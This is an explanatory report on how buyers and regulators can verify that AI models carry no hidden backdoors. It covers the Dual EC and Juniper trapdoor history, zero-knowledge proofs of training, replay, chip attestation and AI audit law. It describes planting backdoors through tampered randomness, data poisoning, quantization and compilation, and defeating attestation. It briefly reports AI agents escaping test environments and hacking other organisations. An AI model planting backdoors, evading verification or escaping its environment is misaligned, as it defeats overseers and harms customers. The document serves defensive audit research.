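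Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and by the end of 2007 most cryptographers considered it dead. Yet dozens of commercial software libraries on NIST's list of validated products included it. CERT/CC, a US centre that collects reports of software flaws, named nine vendors that included Dual EC but left it off by default, and one, RSA Security, that turned it on by default. According to a Reuters report that Bernstein and colleagues cite, the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

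Certification helped Dual EC spread. McAfee told CERT/CC that many vendors used RSA's libraries, whose federal certification gave those vendors a way to certify their own products. As a result, three McAfee products used Dual EC.

In September 2013, the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC. In April 2014, it removed Dual EC from the draft of a revised standard and told buyers to ask vendors whether their products relied on it (NIST, 2014). NIST published the final revision in 2015.

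In May 2014, while the revision was still a draft, a NIST advisory committee convened a panel of outside experts to review how the agency develops its cryptographic standards. Panelist Edward Felten concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to the NSA", according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*. Cryptographer Ron Rivest, also on the panel, wrote that the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable, though users might have suffered little because few may have used Dual EC, Threatpost reported.

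Nobody has published d for the standard constants. To test whether the trapdoor would work in practice, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others replaced the constants in four software libraries with a pair whose secret they knew. They then attacked connections that used TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. With 16 processors, they recovered the state in at most a few seconds for one of RSA's libraries, about an hour for the other, and about three hours for Microsoft's.

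### What the certificate covered

US government agencies require the cryptographic products they buy to be validated under federal standards (FIPS). In a conformance test, a laboratory gives the product fixed inputs and compares its outputs with the correct answers. Passing shows that the software computes the specified function on those inputs, but not that the specification is safe. In this case, the trapdoor worked in any correct implementation of the specification.

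The rules also discouraged vendors from replacing the suspicious constants, P and Q. An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own, but only products that used the published pair were eligible for validation.

Certification missed even ordinary faults. The validated version of OpenSSL, a widely used free library, consistently failed its own self-test when configured to use Dual EC. Statistical tests of the output would not have helped either. Researchers found in 2006 that the output was slightly biased, which is a defect in a random-number generator, but the bias does not indicate who knows d.

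### A changed constant at Juniper

Juniper Networks used Dual EC in ScreenOS, the software for its NetScreen devices, which protect private networks. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened from dozens of versions of the software.

A 2008 release introduced Dual EC with Juniper's own Q. Its output was supposed to feed a second generator, which would have hidden the raw values an attacker needs. But both generators used the same loop counter. Dual EC set the counter to 32, and the second generator never ran because it required a counter of 31 or less. An attack needs about 26 bytes of raw output, and the same release lengthened the random values that devices sent openly from 20 bytes to 32.

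The laboratory that certified ScreenOS under the federal standards based its certification on the second generator and did not notice that this generator never ran. In 2013, Juniper assured customers that its use of Dual EC was safe. CERT/CC relied on vendors' answers and public information, and listed Juniper among the companies that did not enable Dual EC by default.

In 2012, someone altered Juniper's source code, replacing Q and the self-test's expected answer. Anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt traffic from devices running the new versions. Juniper shipped the altered code for more than three years before announcing, in December 2015, that an internal review had found it. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that such decryption was possible by installing their own Q on a real device and decrypting its connections from recorded traffic.

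As far as the researchers could tell, the output before and after the change was cryptographically indistinguishable, so no test of the output would have revealed the change. Comparing the old and new code would have revealed it immediately, but an auditor with only the new version would have seen a constant that looked as arbitrary as the old one. Juniper first responded by restoring its original Q, and it has never explained how it generated that value. It committed to removing Dual EC after press coverage of the researchers' results.

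### Constants that anyone can check

The Certicom patent application also describes a way to avoid the trapdoor. The designer publishes a string of text, applies a hash function (a public function that scrambles its input and is hard to reverse), and uses the result as a coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation. A dishonest designer would have to pick d first and then find a string that hashes to the matching Q, which is infeasible. P has to be fixed in advance or generated the same way. Otherwise, the designer could generate Q honestly and then use d to derive P from it.

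The designer can still try many strings, just as a seller of derivatives can try many sources of random numbers and keep the most profitable result. This doesn't help the designer of Dual EC, because they don't know d for any of the points the strings produce.

With a published string, anyone who checked the constant in the code would also have found the change at Juniper. The intruder could have supplied a new string, but would then not have known the new d. But the method protects only the constants, so it would not have caught the loop counter.

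### Complexity and default in mortgage securities

Coval, Jurek and Stafford recount in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that buyers of mortgage securities relied on rating agencies, which certified most structured securities as virtually risk-free. Many of these securities later failed. If sellers had hidden bad assets in complicated structures, we would expect the more complicated securities to have failed more often and buyers not to have anticipated this.

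Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, examined 2,050 mortgage deals from 1999 to 2007, most of them backed by risky home loans. Each deal turned a pool of loans into several securities, 22,395 in all. The researchers measured a deal's complexity in five ways:

- the number of groups into which it divided the loans;
- the number of securities;
- the length of the prospectus supplement, the document that sets out the deal;
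- the number of pages in it about the loans;
- the number of pages about how payments reach investors.

They combined the five into an index. The average deal had 16 securities and a 147-page supplement, and the most complex had 68 securities and 391 pages. A security counted as in default if, by August 2013, it had lost any principal or an agency had cut its rating to a level that signals default.

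The table shows how results changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in the index, after allowing for the year of issue, the rating and several other features. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.

| | All securities | AAA securities |
|---|---|---|
| Average default rate | 71% | 37% |
| Change in default rate | +2.7 points | +6.2 points |
| The same, allowing for foreclosures among the loans | +2.6 points | +6.1 points |
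| Average yield above the benchmark rate | 92 basis points | 26 basis points |
| Change in that yield | −1.2 basis points | +0.1 basis points |

For AAA securities, the highest rating, 6.2 points is a 17% increase on the average default rate. In the published version, Ghent and colleagues (2019) put the increase at 18% and add that complex deals had lower realized returns. Buyers earned almost nothing for the extra risk. Given the margin of error, AAA investors probably earned less than one additional basis point per standard deviation of complexity. For lower-rated securities, the increase in defaults was only 0.7 points and not statistically significant. Almost all of those rated A or BBB defaulted regardless of complexity.

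Foreclosures explain very little of the effect. A link between complexity and bad loans would not have been suspicious in itself, because structuring was meant to make safe securities from risky loans. Ghent and colleagues suggest instead that complicated payment rules let cash flow to junior tranches while the loans were still performing well, which left the senior tranches with less protection later. Issuers usually owned the most junior tranche.

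They cite a press report about Carrington Capital Management, which managed the loans in some deals and also owned the junior tranche. Carrington allegedly released millions of dollars to its own tranche by modifying troubled loans so that they counted as up to date.

This explanation differs from Arora and colleagues' theory, in which a dishonest seller packs bad loans into chosen pools, which would raise foreclosures there. If packing were the main cause, controlling for foreclosures should have removed much of the effect. However, Ghent and colleagues didn't test the theory directly. They left out CDOs, the securities in the theory, partly because data on them were so hard to get.

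Other markets show a similar pattern. De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues found that more complex structured products in Brazil had lower realized returns.

### Other explanations for the losses

A determined buyer could read a 391-page document in days and, with some programming, work out who gets paid in a given scenario. This takes effort, but it is not a hard computational problem. The index mostly measures this kind of effort. Ghent and colleagues likewise interpret their results as evidence that issuers made it laborious for buyers to learn the quality of what they were buying.

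Poor data could also have misled buyers. The researchers lacked detailed information about loan quality for more than half of the securities, and they cite studies that found lenders and issuers had misreported it. More computing power would not give a buyer the facts missing from false loan records.

Rating agencies had a conflict of interest too, because issuers paid for the ratings. Ghent and colleagues found no evidence that the agencies understood that complex deals were riskier. The agencies may have been unable to work this out, or they may have had little reason to try.

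Sellers may also have been wrong about the risks. Ghent and colleagues cite research showing that subprime executives did not expect house prices to fall substantially. In the theory, the seller knows which assets are bad, but a seller who makes the same mistake as the buyer isn't hiding anything.

The study rules out one simpler explanation, that careless underwriters preferred complicated deals. Even among deals from the same underwriter, those one standard deviation more complex had a default rate 2.5 percentage points higher. But underwriters chose each deal's complexity, so the comparison is not an experiment.

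Evidence for computational hiding would have to show that sellers knew which assets were bad, that they concentrated those assets in particular securities, and that buyers with the same data could not feasibly have found the pattern. Default rates and yields can't show any of this. Records of what sellers knew when they assembled the deals might settle the first two points, but the third would still depend on a hardness assumption.

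### Making issuers keep some of the risk

After the crisis, lawmakers tried to give issuers a reason to care about quality. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 requires most US issuers of asset-backed securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. Pools of safer mortgages are among the exemptions. The issuer can keep 5% of every tranche, a junior slice worth 5% of the deal, or a mixture of the two. The European Union has a similar 5% rule.

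Keeping a junior slice of each deal discourages bad loans in general, but unlike keeping a share of every tranche, it also gives the bank a reason to pack them into one deal. Suppose a bank sells two deals of $100 million each, and the loans will lose $10 million in total. If the bank keeps 5% of every tranche, it bears $500,000 of the losses however it distributes the bad loans. If it keeps a $5 million junior slice of each deal, it bears all $10 million when it spreads the bad loans evenly, but only $5 million when it packs them into one deal, and buyers bear the other $5 million.

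Holding the junior slice did not prevent the problems that Ghent and colleagues describe, and gave issuers a reason to divert cash to that slice. Recent results for securities backed by commercial property loans raise the same concern. Their junior slices have earned high returns, partly because the loans were managed in ways that postponed losses and kept cash flowing to the retained interests.

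Simpler deals may do more for buyers. Billio, Dufour and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity and the default risk of mortgage-backed securities*, studied European rules that reward simple, transparent and standardized securitizations. Annual delinquency rates were 0.77% lower for deals that met the criteria, and up to 0.38% lower for mortgages issued after the rules were announced than for earlier ones. Issuers decide whether to seek the label, so those with better loans may have been more likely to apply. European issuers also had to keep a 5% stake both before and after the change, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of retention.

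### Known cases in deployed AI models

Dual EC is the stronger precedent for AI audits. It had a real computational trapdoor, passed certification and reached customers. At Juniper, an intruder substituted a constant that the certificate did not protect. The mortgage losses fit the theory of hidden lemons, but the other explanations fit at least as well.

Published research on cryptographically hidden backdoors in AI, from the 2022 proofs to the 2026 implementations, describes models that researchers altered themselves. None of the work discussed so far identifies a deployed model with such a backdoor, but these researchers did not survey deployed products.

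How much we can infer from the lack of known cases depends on how one would be discovered, since inspecting the weights may not reveal a backdoor. Dual EC became a scandal when memos leaked six years after the public warning, and a source code review uncovered the change at Juniper. A similar leak might expose a backdoored AI model, or someone might catch the backdoor in use.

Suppose, for illustration, that each planted backdoor independently has a 5% chance a year of becoming public in one of these ways. The chance of hearing of no case in three years would be 86% with one backdoored model in use, 21% with ten, and practically zero with 100. Hearing of none would then be good evidence against widespread use but almost no evidence against a single backdoored model. Nobody knows the real rate, and it may be much lower for a developer that keeps few records.

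## Tested protocols for proving how a model was made and which model is running

If inspecting a finished model can't rule out a backdoor, a buyer can ask for evidence of how the developer made it. This evidence has to cover more than the data and the training code, because the Fourier backdoor requires tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore list three remedies:

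- The buyer supplies the random numbers.
- The developer proves that it sampled them properly.
- Several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate them together by tossing coins.

The first is the simplest, but it gives Snoogle's power to whoever supplies the random lists. A regulator who supplies them for a bank's classifier could plant the same backdoor and keep the key. The second is difficult because you can't tell from a number how someone chose it. The third works even if none of the participants trust each other.

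### A joint coin toss

Suppose the bank and Snoogle each announce a random string and combine the two. Whoever speaks second can choose the result. A commitment prevents this. To commit to a value, a party publishes a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the value, and for which the party can't feasibly find a second value that fits. The toss then has four steps:

1. The bank picks a random string a and some random padding, and sends Snoogle a hash of both.
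2. Snoogle picks a string b and sends it.
3. The bank reveals a and the padding, and Snoogle checks them against the hash.
4. Both compute the seed, which has a 1 wherever a and b differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

If a is 10110010 and b is 01101100, the seed is 11011110. Snoogle chose b without knowing a, so if the bank picked a at random, every seed was equally likely. The bank couldn't influence the seed either, because it fixed a before it saw b. Without the padding, Snoogle could find a by hashing all 256 eight-bit strings.

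The bank learns the seed first, so it could refuse to reveal its committed value *a* when it dislikes the result. If Snoogle committed instead, it would have that option, so the party with more to gain from cheating should not be the one to commit. A contract can also treat any refusal as a failed audit.

A real seed would have about 256 bits, and a public pseudorandom generator would expand it into all the random numbers that training needs. Snoogle should commit to the data, the code and the architecture before the toss, or it could adapt them to the seed. Restarts also need a rule, because a developer who can try 1,000 seeds in private can deliver a model with a property that only one in 1,000 honest runs would produce.

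Tan, Gascón and colleagues show in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) that a developer who picks the seed can bias a model even while training it correctly. They propose proving instead that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, which doesn't depend on the seed. This works only when training is a convex optimization problem, as in logistic regression, which rules out most neural networks. It also wouldn't stop the Fourier backdoor, even when choosing the output weights is a convex problem, because Snoogle tampers with the features before that step.

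### Proving that a model is nearly the best available

A buyer may care more about whether a model is good than about how it was made. In the MIT lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller who asks $1 million for a model that is 80% accurate. The buyer can measure that accuracy with a random test, but it is much harder to find out whether 80% is excellent for this task or whether a competitor could reach 95%.

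Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, define what the seller has to prove. Let L(h) be the error rate of model h, and let H be an agreed class of models. The seller must convince the buyer that

L(h) ≤ min L(f) + ε,

where the minimum is over all models f in H. An honest seller should nearly always succeed. A dishonest one should nearly always fail, even with unlimited computing power.

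For a simple case, let H contain every rule that approves applicants above some credit score. The seller points out that 10% of all applicants scored below 600 and repaid, while another 10% scored 600 or more and defaulted. Any cut-off of 600 or higher wrongly rejects the first group, and any lower cut-off wrongly accepts the second. No rule in H can therefore have an error rate below 10%. The buyer has to check only two percentages. (The evidence is incomplete, since a cut-off of 600 is itself wrong 20% of the time. The best error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.)

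For some richer classes, the seller sends a simplified table of the whole population, and the buyer tests whether its own random examples fit the table. The buyer needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class (a measure of its flexibility), while learning without help takes about d/ε². With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 32,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring constants.

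The saving can't be much larger in general. Shafer cites a 2023 proof that every class needs at least about √d/ε² examples, and Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues found a class for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, beat the lower bound in a setting where each input has only one possible label.

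These theorems concern how many examples are needed, and the papers give no running times for modern networks. Their advantage is that the buyer has to trust only its own examples. But the guarantee covers only average error, so a classifier with a backdoor passes as easily as a clean one.

### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. For training, the developer proves that they know a dataset and a set of weights that match two published commitments, and that running a stated procedure on the dataset produces those weights.

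To prove this, the developer first rewrites the whole computation as equations between whole numbers. Most of a neural network's computation is long sums of products. A method called sumcheck lets a checker verify such a sum without adding it up. For example, the developer might claim that 2x + 3y + xy, added over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1, comes to 11.

1. The developer adds up the two cases for y and sends what is left, 5x + 3. The checker evaluates it at 0 and 1, gets 3 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 11.
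2. The checker picks a random x, say 7, where 5x + 3 is 38. The developer sends the original expression with x = 7, which is 10y + 14. Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and 24, which add up to 38.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 4, where 10y + 14 is 54, and evaluates the original expression once at x = 7 and y = 4. It is also 54.

A developer who claimed that the sum was 12 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and real systems choose x from about 2²⁵⁶ values, so the random choice almost certainly exposes the lie. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. At the end, the developer opens its commitment to the weights at the random point, so the checker never sees the weights. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, such as exponentials, the protocol uses a public table of correct values instead.

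### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the published systems. The developer has to account for every intermediate value, so proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, processed one layer at a time. The first row of the table comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows give some of the figures collected in the review. Hardware and security levels differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

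| What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One full training step (2024) | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 15 minutes |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens (2024) | 13 billion weights | 13 minutes |
| A generated text | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 1 minute for 86 tokens |
| A generated text | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 1 second for 53 tokens |
| One fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | about 4 minutes |

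The fourth row comes from Attestable, a company that sells such proofs, and suggests that proving a model's answers is becoming practical. Proving its training remains much harder. In the last row, fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model, yet the proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step, so an hour of fine-tuning would need about six weeks of proving.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. A laptop can check a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 0.13 seconds, though the developer would need about 2 to 3.6 days to prove all of them. A smaller kind of model may matter more to a bank. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) built the first such proof for XGBoost, a decision-tree method that works very well on tables of data.

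Nobody has used this kind of proof on the training of a frontier model. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a design that would add an estimated 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, compared with an earlier estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead. The overhead is lower because the developer would prove only randomly chosen parts of the run. Recorders on the network cables between machines would prevent the developer from inventing records of a run that never happened. The researchers expect a first version to take about three years to build, and they list 13 open problems.

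They also point out that the existing proofs use whole numbers, while graphics processors (GPUs) compute with rounded decimals, so the developer proves a slightly different computation from the one that ran. This difference matters little for checking one answer, but over a long training run the two computations could end in different weights.

A buyer who relies on a zero-knowledge proof has to trust the proof software and some hardness assumptions, but not the developer or a chip maker. Many of the proof systems for large models use elliptic curves, so a developer with a large quantum computer could pass off different weights as the ones it committed to.

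### Proving an audit result

Proving the result of an audit takes much less computation than proving the training. In Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. The developer then runs the model on them and proves the resulting score, which can measure general performance, a gap between two groups, or how often the model refuses harmful requests.

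This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. It also prevents a bank from recognising a regulator's queries and answering them with a different model, because every answer has to come from the committed weights.

The developer commits to a model once, which takes about two minutes per billion weights. For a text of 512 tokens, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements of each type of operation on artificial data, so a complete proof might take longer. The proof covers a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers, but customers may be using the original.

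The method's name stands for "proof of training", but it gives no evidence of how the developer trained the model. A backdoored model would pass for the same reason that it passes a random test. ZkAudit, a 2024 system, combines the two kinds of evidence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, and later proves the answers to auditors' questions about the weights or the data. The largest model that Liang and colleagues list for ZkAudit has 3.5 million weights.

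A developer could also prove the result of a formal verification, which is a strong guarantee. *Certified but Private* (2026) does this in 45 seconds, but for a very small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three layers of 20 units.

Some audit results depend on human judgement, such as ratings of how harmful a reply is. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that, in a standard idealized model, no zero-knowledge method can handle every computation that consults an outside source of this kind. This limit does not apply if the source signs each answer. An auditor could therefore give its raters signing keys, and the developer could prove that the score follows from the signed ratings.

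### Running the training again

Another way to check a training run is to repeat it. Until recently this gave only an approximate match, because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. Different chips add long sums in different orders, so two honest runs produce different weights, and an auditor can't distinguish these differences from the effects of slight tampering.

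Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, solve this by fixing the order of operations on every chip. Two providers who train the same model must then get exactly the same weights. If they don't, a referee finds out who is wrong:

1. Both providers send hashes of their weights at the halfway point. If the hashes agree, the runs diverged later, and otherwise earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the first disputed step, in 17 comparisons for a run of 100,000 steps.
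2. The same kind of search within that step finds the first disputed operation.
3. The referee carries out that single operation.

The buyer needs only one honest provider, and the referee needs very little computing power. Training twice at least doubles the computing needed, and the fixed order adds more, but the total stays below ten times that of one ordinary run.

The largest public test so far is a language model from the company Gensyn with 1.61 billion weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published the model's data, code and a hash for each of its 80,957 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the resulting hash with the published one. No single volunteer could replay the whole run, so the team hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

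Training on 48 GPUs ran at about a fifth of the usual speed, or a seventh with a hash computed after every step. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and does worse on standard tests. Auditors can recompute every random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. But Gensyn didn't use a joint coin toss to choose the seed, and its library of reproducible operations is proprietary, so auditors who use the library have to trust the company's software.

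### Replaying one step in a hundred

A developer that wants to keep its data secret can't let outsiders replay its training, so *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) runs the checks on the developer's own machines. At each training step, a program records a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the weights, and links each record to the previous one. It also replays a random 1% of the steps. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, the protocol increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

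In tests, the system almost always noticed when someone added, removed or replaced enough training data to plant a backdoor by known methods. These changes were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch. If a developer falsifies k steps and the program replays each step with probability 1%, the developer has at least a 0.99^k chance of escaping detection. That chance is about 5% for 300 false steps and 99% for one. A developer could train honestly and then replace the weights in one false step. Always replaying the last step, and any step with an unusually large change, would make this harder.

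Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer can't imitate the checking program, alter it or extract its keys. This is a strong assumption, because the program runs on a computer that the developer controls and only obfuscation protects it. They suggest a zero-knowledge proof as the rigorous alternative, but use obfuscation because it is faster.

### Trusting the chip

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in a chip maker. A suitable chip contains a secret signing key and a certificate from the maker. To find out what is running, the buyer sends the chip a new random number. The chip hashes the program it has loaded, and that program hashes the model's weights. The chip signs both hashes together with the number, and the buyer compares the hashes with those of the audited model. The new number prevents the developer from reusing old signed hashes.

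Intel has offered this kind of hardware protection since 2015, and Nvidia brought it to AI chips with the H100 in 2023. Of the methods here, it slows computation the least by far. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on the H100.

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan warn of bugs and of side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing, and advise against trusting companies blindly. Known attacks support these warnings. In 2018, the researchers who found the Foreshadow flaw extracted an Intel processor's attestation key. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. Intel fixed that flaw, but in 2025 another team published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with a device costing less than $1,000. The team extracted attestation keys from up-to-date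 machines and showed that a dishonest operator could pretend to run AI models under Nvidia's protection.

Chip makers generally don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre, but in an AI audit the developer often owns the machine used to check its claims.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a handful of companies control the designs, which is a problem if rival states need to verify each other's models. They expect chips made for this purpose to take six to ten years. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes recorders on the network cables that commit to all the traffic, and isolated computers that re-run random samples to check that only approved models are in use. The parties then have to trust only a few simple devices, which they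 can build and guard together.

### Changes after the audit

Even a perfect audit applies only to the version the auditor examined. Before release, developers often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits to save memory. They also compile it into code for a particular chip and surround it with software that filters requests, adds instructions or chooses between several models. Any of these steps can change its behaviour.

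The change can also be deliberate. Many sets of full-precision weights round to the same quantized model, so good behaviour before rounding doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built language models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully once a user had quantized them. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues inserted a backdoor during compilation, so neither the training data nor the original weights showed any sign of it.

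Several ordinary tools help to connect the audited model with the one in use, but each settles a different question:

| Tool | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Whether two files are identical | Whether the file is in use |
| Digital signature | Who approved the file | Whether they were right to |
| Reproducible build | Whether the released file comes from the stated weights, code and tools | Whether those are safe |
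| Attestation | Which program and weights a chip has loaded | Whether the chip is secure, and what other software does to the input and output |

A reproducible build is a conversion that gives exactly the same file whenever anyone repeats it. It lets an auditor who examined the original weights confirm that the quantized file came from them, but not that the two behave alike. The safest course is to audit the final package, including the filters and instructions, and then sign its hash. Attestation can show that a server has loaded the package with that hash. The developer has to repeat the process after every update, which is expensive if updates come weekly.

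Customers can also keep evidence of their own. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand et al., 2024) notes that a developer might submit a different model or dataset for a later audit from the one that produced a disputed decision. Its system, Arc, gives each customer a short cryptographic receipt that links the decision to the model and its training data. An applicant refused a loan could later demand an explanation and check that it concerns the same model. Several computers carry out the audit jointly without seeing the secret data, and at least one of them must be honest.

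### When the developer writes the recipe

Even with better technology, any proof of training can show only that the developer followed a recipe, so its value depends on who wrote that recipe.

Suppose first that the bank chooses the architecture, the data and the procedure, a joint coin toss sets the seed, and Snoogle supplies only computing power. A valid proof of training then means that Snoogle can't have planted the Fourier backdoor, the ReLU variant or the cancellation in a network's first layer, because each requires tampered random numbers.

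Now suppose that Snoogle also chooses the data. It can add examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger, then commit to the whole dataset and truthfully prove that it trained the model on that dataset. In experiments that Souly, Rando and colleagues published in 2025, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion weights. At 1,000 tokens each, that many documents would make up less than a millionth of OPEN-1B's training data. Liu and Sharma's system can show whether a particular text was in the training data, but the bank would have to know which text to ask about.

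If Snoogle designs the architecture, it can include a signature check among the layers. Following that recipe honestly produces a backdoored model with a valid proof. The bank might notice the check by reading the recipe. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that ordinary proofs of training can't keep the procedure secret, because anyone who checks the proof has to know it. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the architecture secret, which protects the developer's business but stops the bank from inspecting the architecture for the flaw.

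Most buyers are in one of these weaker positions. They pay a developer because it knows which data, architecture and procedure to use. Goldwasser and colleagues, who proposed the remedies for tampered randomness, call this case considerably harder and leave it to future work.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out that skewed data raise the same problem for quality, because a proof that training was executed correctly can't reveal the skew. They instead prove that the model is nearly the best available. This works no matter who wrote the training procedure, but a classifier with a backdoor can still pass this check.

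A buyer can reduce the problem by getting the recipe and the training from different companies. Snoogle could sell the bank a written recipe and a dataset, and a second company could train the model with a jointly generated random seed and prove that it did so. Independent experts could review the recipe once for many buyers. Flaws are harder to hide in a recipe than in a list of weights, because a recipe is far shorter and is written for people to understand. The dataset remains the weak point, because a few hundred harmful documents among hundreds of millions may look harmless even to someone who reads them.

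## What audit laws, audit practice and purchase contracts secure today

A buyer or auditor needs a legal right to obtain evidence of how a developer trained a model. As of December 2026, the European Commission has the broadest such rights. Most buyers get only the evidence that the developer publishes or agrees by contract to provide.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission's powers that matter most for audits are in Articles 91 and 92. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient,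 or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access for an evaluation can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and anything else the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record its tests, which makes it harder for the developer to study them and prepare answers for the next round.

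The Commission, not the developer, chooses the evaluators. It can use its own staff or appoint outside experts to work on its behalf. When it appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but must give reasons.

These powers also cover how a model was developed. Annex XI of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires documentation of the training methods, the main design choices, and the origin and selection of the data. This documentation would not let someone repeat the training, because the annex doesn't ask for random seeds or saved weights. The Commission would have to request those as additional information. A developer that lies about its random numbers risks a fine, but inspecting the weights would not expose the lie if the developer had planted the Fourier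 backdoor.

Buyers benefit only indirectly. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model must receive some information about the model, including the type and origin of the training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's text of Annex XII. The company can also complain to the Commission but can't order an evaluation.

A bank that buys a loan classifier from Snoogle, the dishonest contractor in the earlier examples, gets even less, because the classifier is not a general-purpose model. The Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, but the duties for high-risk uses don't begin until December 2027, and even then developers can generally assess their own compliance.

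The powers also remain largely untested. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Act exempts research, and legal experts disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing.

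### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish a safety framework and to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so the developer decides whether to hire an evaluator, whom to hire and what to show them.

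SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the definition is narrow, covering mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack by OpenAI's agents did not trigger the duty to report, and a secret change to loan decisions probably would not either.

Congress is considering three stronger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would do this:

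- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

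Evaluators inside a company could watch training, which the buyer of a finished model can't do. If their mandate covered the records, they could also see who chose the data and the random numbers. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Its liability rule, as Transformer describes it, fits Snoogle's case poorly, because a backdoor does what Snoogle intended and the bank is a customer, not a third party.

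### What the US government asks for as a buyer

Federal agencies could use their contracts to demand access to the AI models they buy. Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, instead told officials to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors of language models to disclose their weights. The order concerns political bias, and it requires contracts to specify that models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

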